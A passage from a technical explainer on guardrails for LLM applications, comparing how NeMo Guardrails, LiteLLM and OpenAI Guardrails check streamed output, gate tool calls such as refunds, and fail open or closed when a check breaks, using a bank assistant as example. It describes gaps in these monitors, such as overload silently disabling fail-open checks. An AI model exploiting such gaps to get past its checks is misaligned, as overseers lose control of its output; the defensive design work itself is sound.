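Small chunks give the rails less text to check. An assistant might open with "Here is how to tell which share to buy", compare two companies at length, and end with "Northgate wins on every count." A check on the last 70 tokens might find only praise for a company and miss the investment advice. NVIDIA says larger chunks give a rail more meaningful text but add delay. Small chunks also require more checks, each of which could raise a false alarm. A 500-token answer needs ten checks with 50-token chunks and three with 200-token chunks.

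Checking each chunk before sending it does not retract earlier chunks that passed. If the objectionable meaning only becomes clear in the third chunk, the customer already has the first two.

NVIDIA leaves the application to handle an interruption that comes after objectionable text has already reached the user. The error arrives in the same stream as the answer, and NVIDIA's sample code prints everything it receives, so a product built from that code would show the customer half a sentence followed by raw JSON. The bank's chat window could instead remove the partial answer and show a notice, although a quick reader may have seen the tip, and a voice assistant can't remove what it has already said.

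IORails handles tool calls in a stream more strictly than text. According to NVIDIA, it collects their fragments, validates the complete calls after the stream ends, and releases them only if they pass. A customer may therefore see a sentence that a rail later blocks, but the application never receives a blocked tool call, such as a refund request. Input rails finish before any text appears, because speculative generation doesn't work with streaming.

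If a developer configures output rails and requests a stream without enabling the chunked checks, NeMo Guardrails raises an error instead of silently skipping the rails. NVIDIA's *Releases* lists this behavior among the fixes in a 2025 version, so older installations may behave differently.

### Guardrails for only one kind of request

LiteLLM's `stream_scope` setting lets an administrator restrict a guardrail to streamed or non-streamed requests. By default, the guardrail covers both. A bank might run a quick check on its streamed chat and a slower, more thorough one on non-streamed overnight work, where nobody is waiting.

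If the administrator sets up only the first of these, the nightly complaints job loses its check, because it asks for each summary in one piece. This happens even if `default_on` is true. The calling program decides whether to stream, so a developer who changes that choice to make a page load faster may also change which guardrails run. To cover everything, the administrator needs either the default scope or a pair of guardrails that together handle both kinds of request. (Live audio transcription counts as streaming.)

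An invalid `stream_scope` in a configuration file is less dangerous because LiteLLM ignores the value at startup, logs a warning and runs the guardrail on both kinds.

LiteLLM also has a `logging_only` mode, which runs the check in the background after the call and records what it would have blocked. This mode offers no protection, but it lets operators test a guardrail on live traffic, as the inactive `enforce` option in NeMo Guardrails would have allowed.

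### What each system does when a check breaks

A check may return no verdict because its model is unavailable, its credentials have expired or a developer has misspelt the model's name. By default, OpenAI Guardrails lets the request continue and reports the broken check as one that didn't trigger. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe mode", although Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe defaults" for nearly the opposite idea, refusing access unless something permits it. To make errors stop the request, a developer has to set `raise_guardrail_errors` to true.

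IORails stops a request if the message breaks a rule or if the rail can't reach a verdict. In the first case, the customer gets "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." In the second, the customer gets "I'm sorry, an internal error has occurred." Only the second kind of request may be worth retrying.

LLMRails also stops when the action behind a rail fails. NVIDIA says the Colang runtime handles the failure and produces the same internal-error sentence. For the `check()` function, however, NVIDIA specifies a `BLOCKED` status after such a failure only on IORails, so a bank that uses `check()` with LLMRails should make a rail fail on purpose to see which status comes back. NVIDIA's *Exceptions and Error Handling* describes a setting, `enable_rails_exceptions`, that makes genuine violations easier to recognise on LLMRails by returning a labelled exception instead of the stock refusal.

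Neither engine can fail closed on an error that the check doesn't report. The 2023 self-check that read "Unclear" as approval returned a normal verdict, so the runtime continued. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the 2025 version also fixed a bug in parallel mode, where earlier versions didn't always correctly set the flag that stops a request after a violation or error.

Failing closed has the advantage of exposing faults. On the bank's production server, where the missing Presidio library sent the configuration to LLMRails, the first request that runs the masking rail would fail, as NVIDIA explains. Customers would get internal-error messages, and somebody would investigate that morning. If a model name were misspelt in OpenAI Guardrails' default mode, however, every message would pass and the assistant would appear to work normally.

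### Availability against safety

The argument for failing open, or letting requests through when a safety check errors, is that a broken check shouldn't take the whole product offline. TrueFoundry, which sells an AI gateway, calls this "the safe default" for its NeMo Guardrails integration, provided the gateway can distinguish an outage from a block. In its design, the HTTP status shows whether the check finished, and the response body contains the verdict. Without that separation, a gateway that ignored errors might also ignore real violations.

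Few published measurements show how often guardrails fail to return a verdict, but an invented example lends the argument some support. Suppose customers send 100,000 messages a month, 1% of them harmful, and the check misses 18% of the harmful ones, as Red Hat's classifier did. About 180 harmful messages get through. If the check also breaks on one message in a thousand, about one of those 100 messages is harmful. Failing closed stops that one, a small gain compared with the 180 the working check missed, and refuses 99 harmless messages.

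The example assumes that failures are brief and unrelated to what people are sending. Akka, which sells software for running agents, argues that a check that fails open would stop enforcing under the same load that makes enforcement matter. Anyone who overloaded the check would also have turned it off. A misspelt model name, meanwhile, breaks the check on every message, not one in a thousand. A bank that fails open therefore needs an alarm based on the number of missing verdicts, and a limit beyond which it stops answering.

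IORails limits how many non-streamed requests it accepts at once. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.guardrails.iorails* gives it 256 workers and a queue with room for 256 more requests. When the queue is full, the next caller gets an error instead of an unchecked answer. LLMRails has no such limit.

Retrying is a sensible first response to a brief outage. LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* shows a policy that runs the same guardrail again after a failure and blocks the request if the second attempt also fails. But the example also treats a flagged message as a failure, so the message is checked again. A pattern search will return the same result each time, but a language model might approve a message it flagged on the first try. It is better to retry only when the check returned no verdict.

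### Choosing for an answer and for a refund

Developers can choose what happens when a check fails to run separately for each check, based on the stakes. Arcjet, a security company, does this in its product for OpenAI's Agents SDK. According to Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard*, the product denies a tool call by default if the guard on tool calls breaks, but lets user text through if the text screening breaks.

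For an ordinary chat answer, the bank can start the model before the check finishes and hold the response until the verdict arrives. If the check only keeps the assistant off politics, it is reasonable to fail open and send the answer without a verdict, because the worst result is an unwanted political answer. If the check looks for other customers' account numbers in the answer, the bank should fail closed and check each chunk before sending it, because the disclosure can't be undone.

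A refund needs a check that finishes before the refund function runs and that blocks the refund if the check itself fails. OpenAI likewise advises failing closed in cybersecurity work if a review times out or becomes unavailable.

A system can fail closed on a refund by delaying it instead of refusing it. The Agents SDK can save a run that is waiting for approval and continue it later. If the check on `issue_refund` goes down for ten minutes, the bank can leave the refund pending and tell the customer so. A ten-minute delay is better than sending the refund to the wrong account, because the bank may never recover the money.
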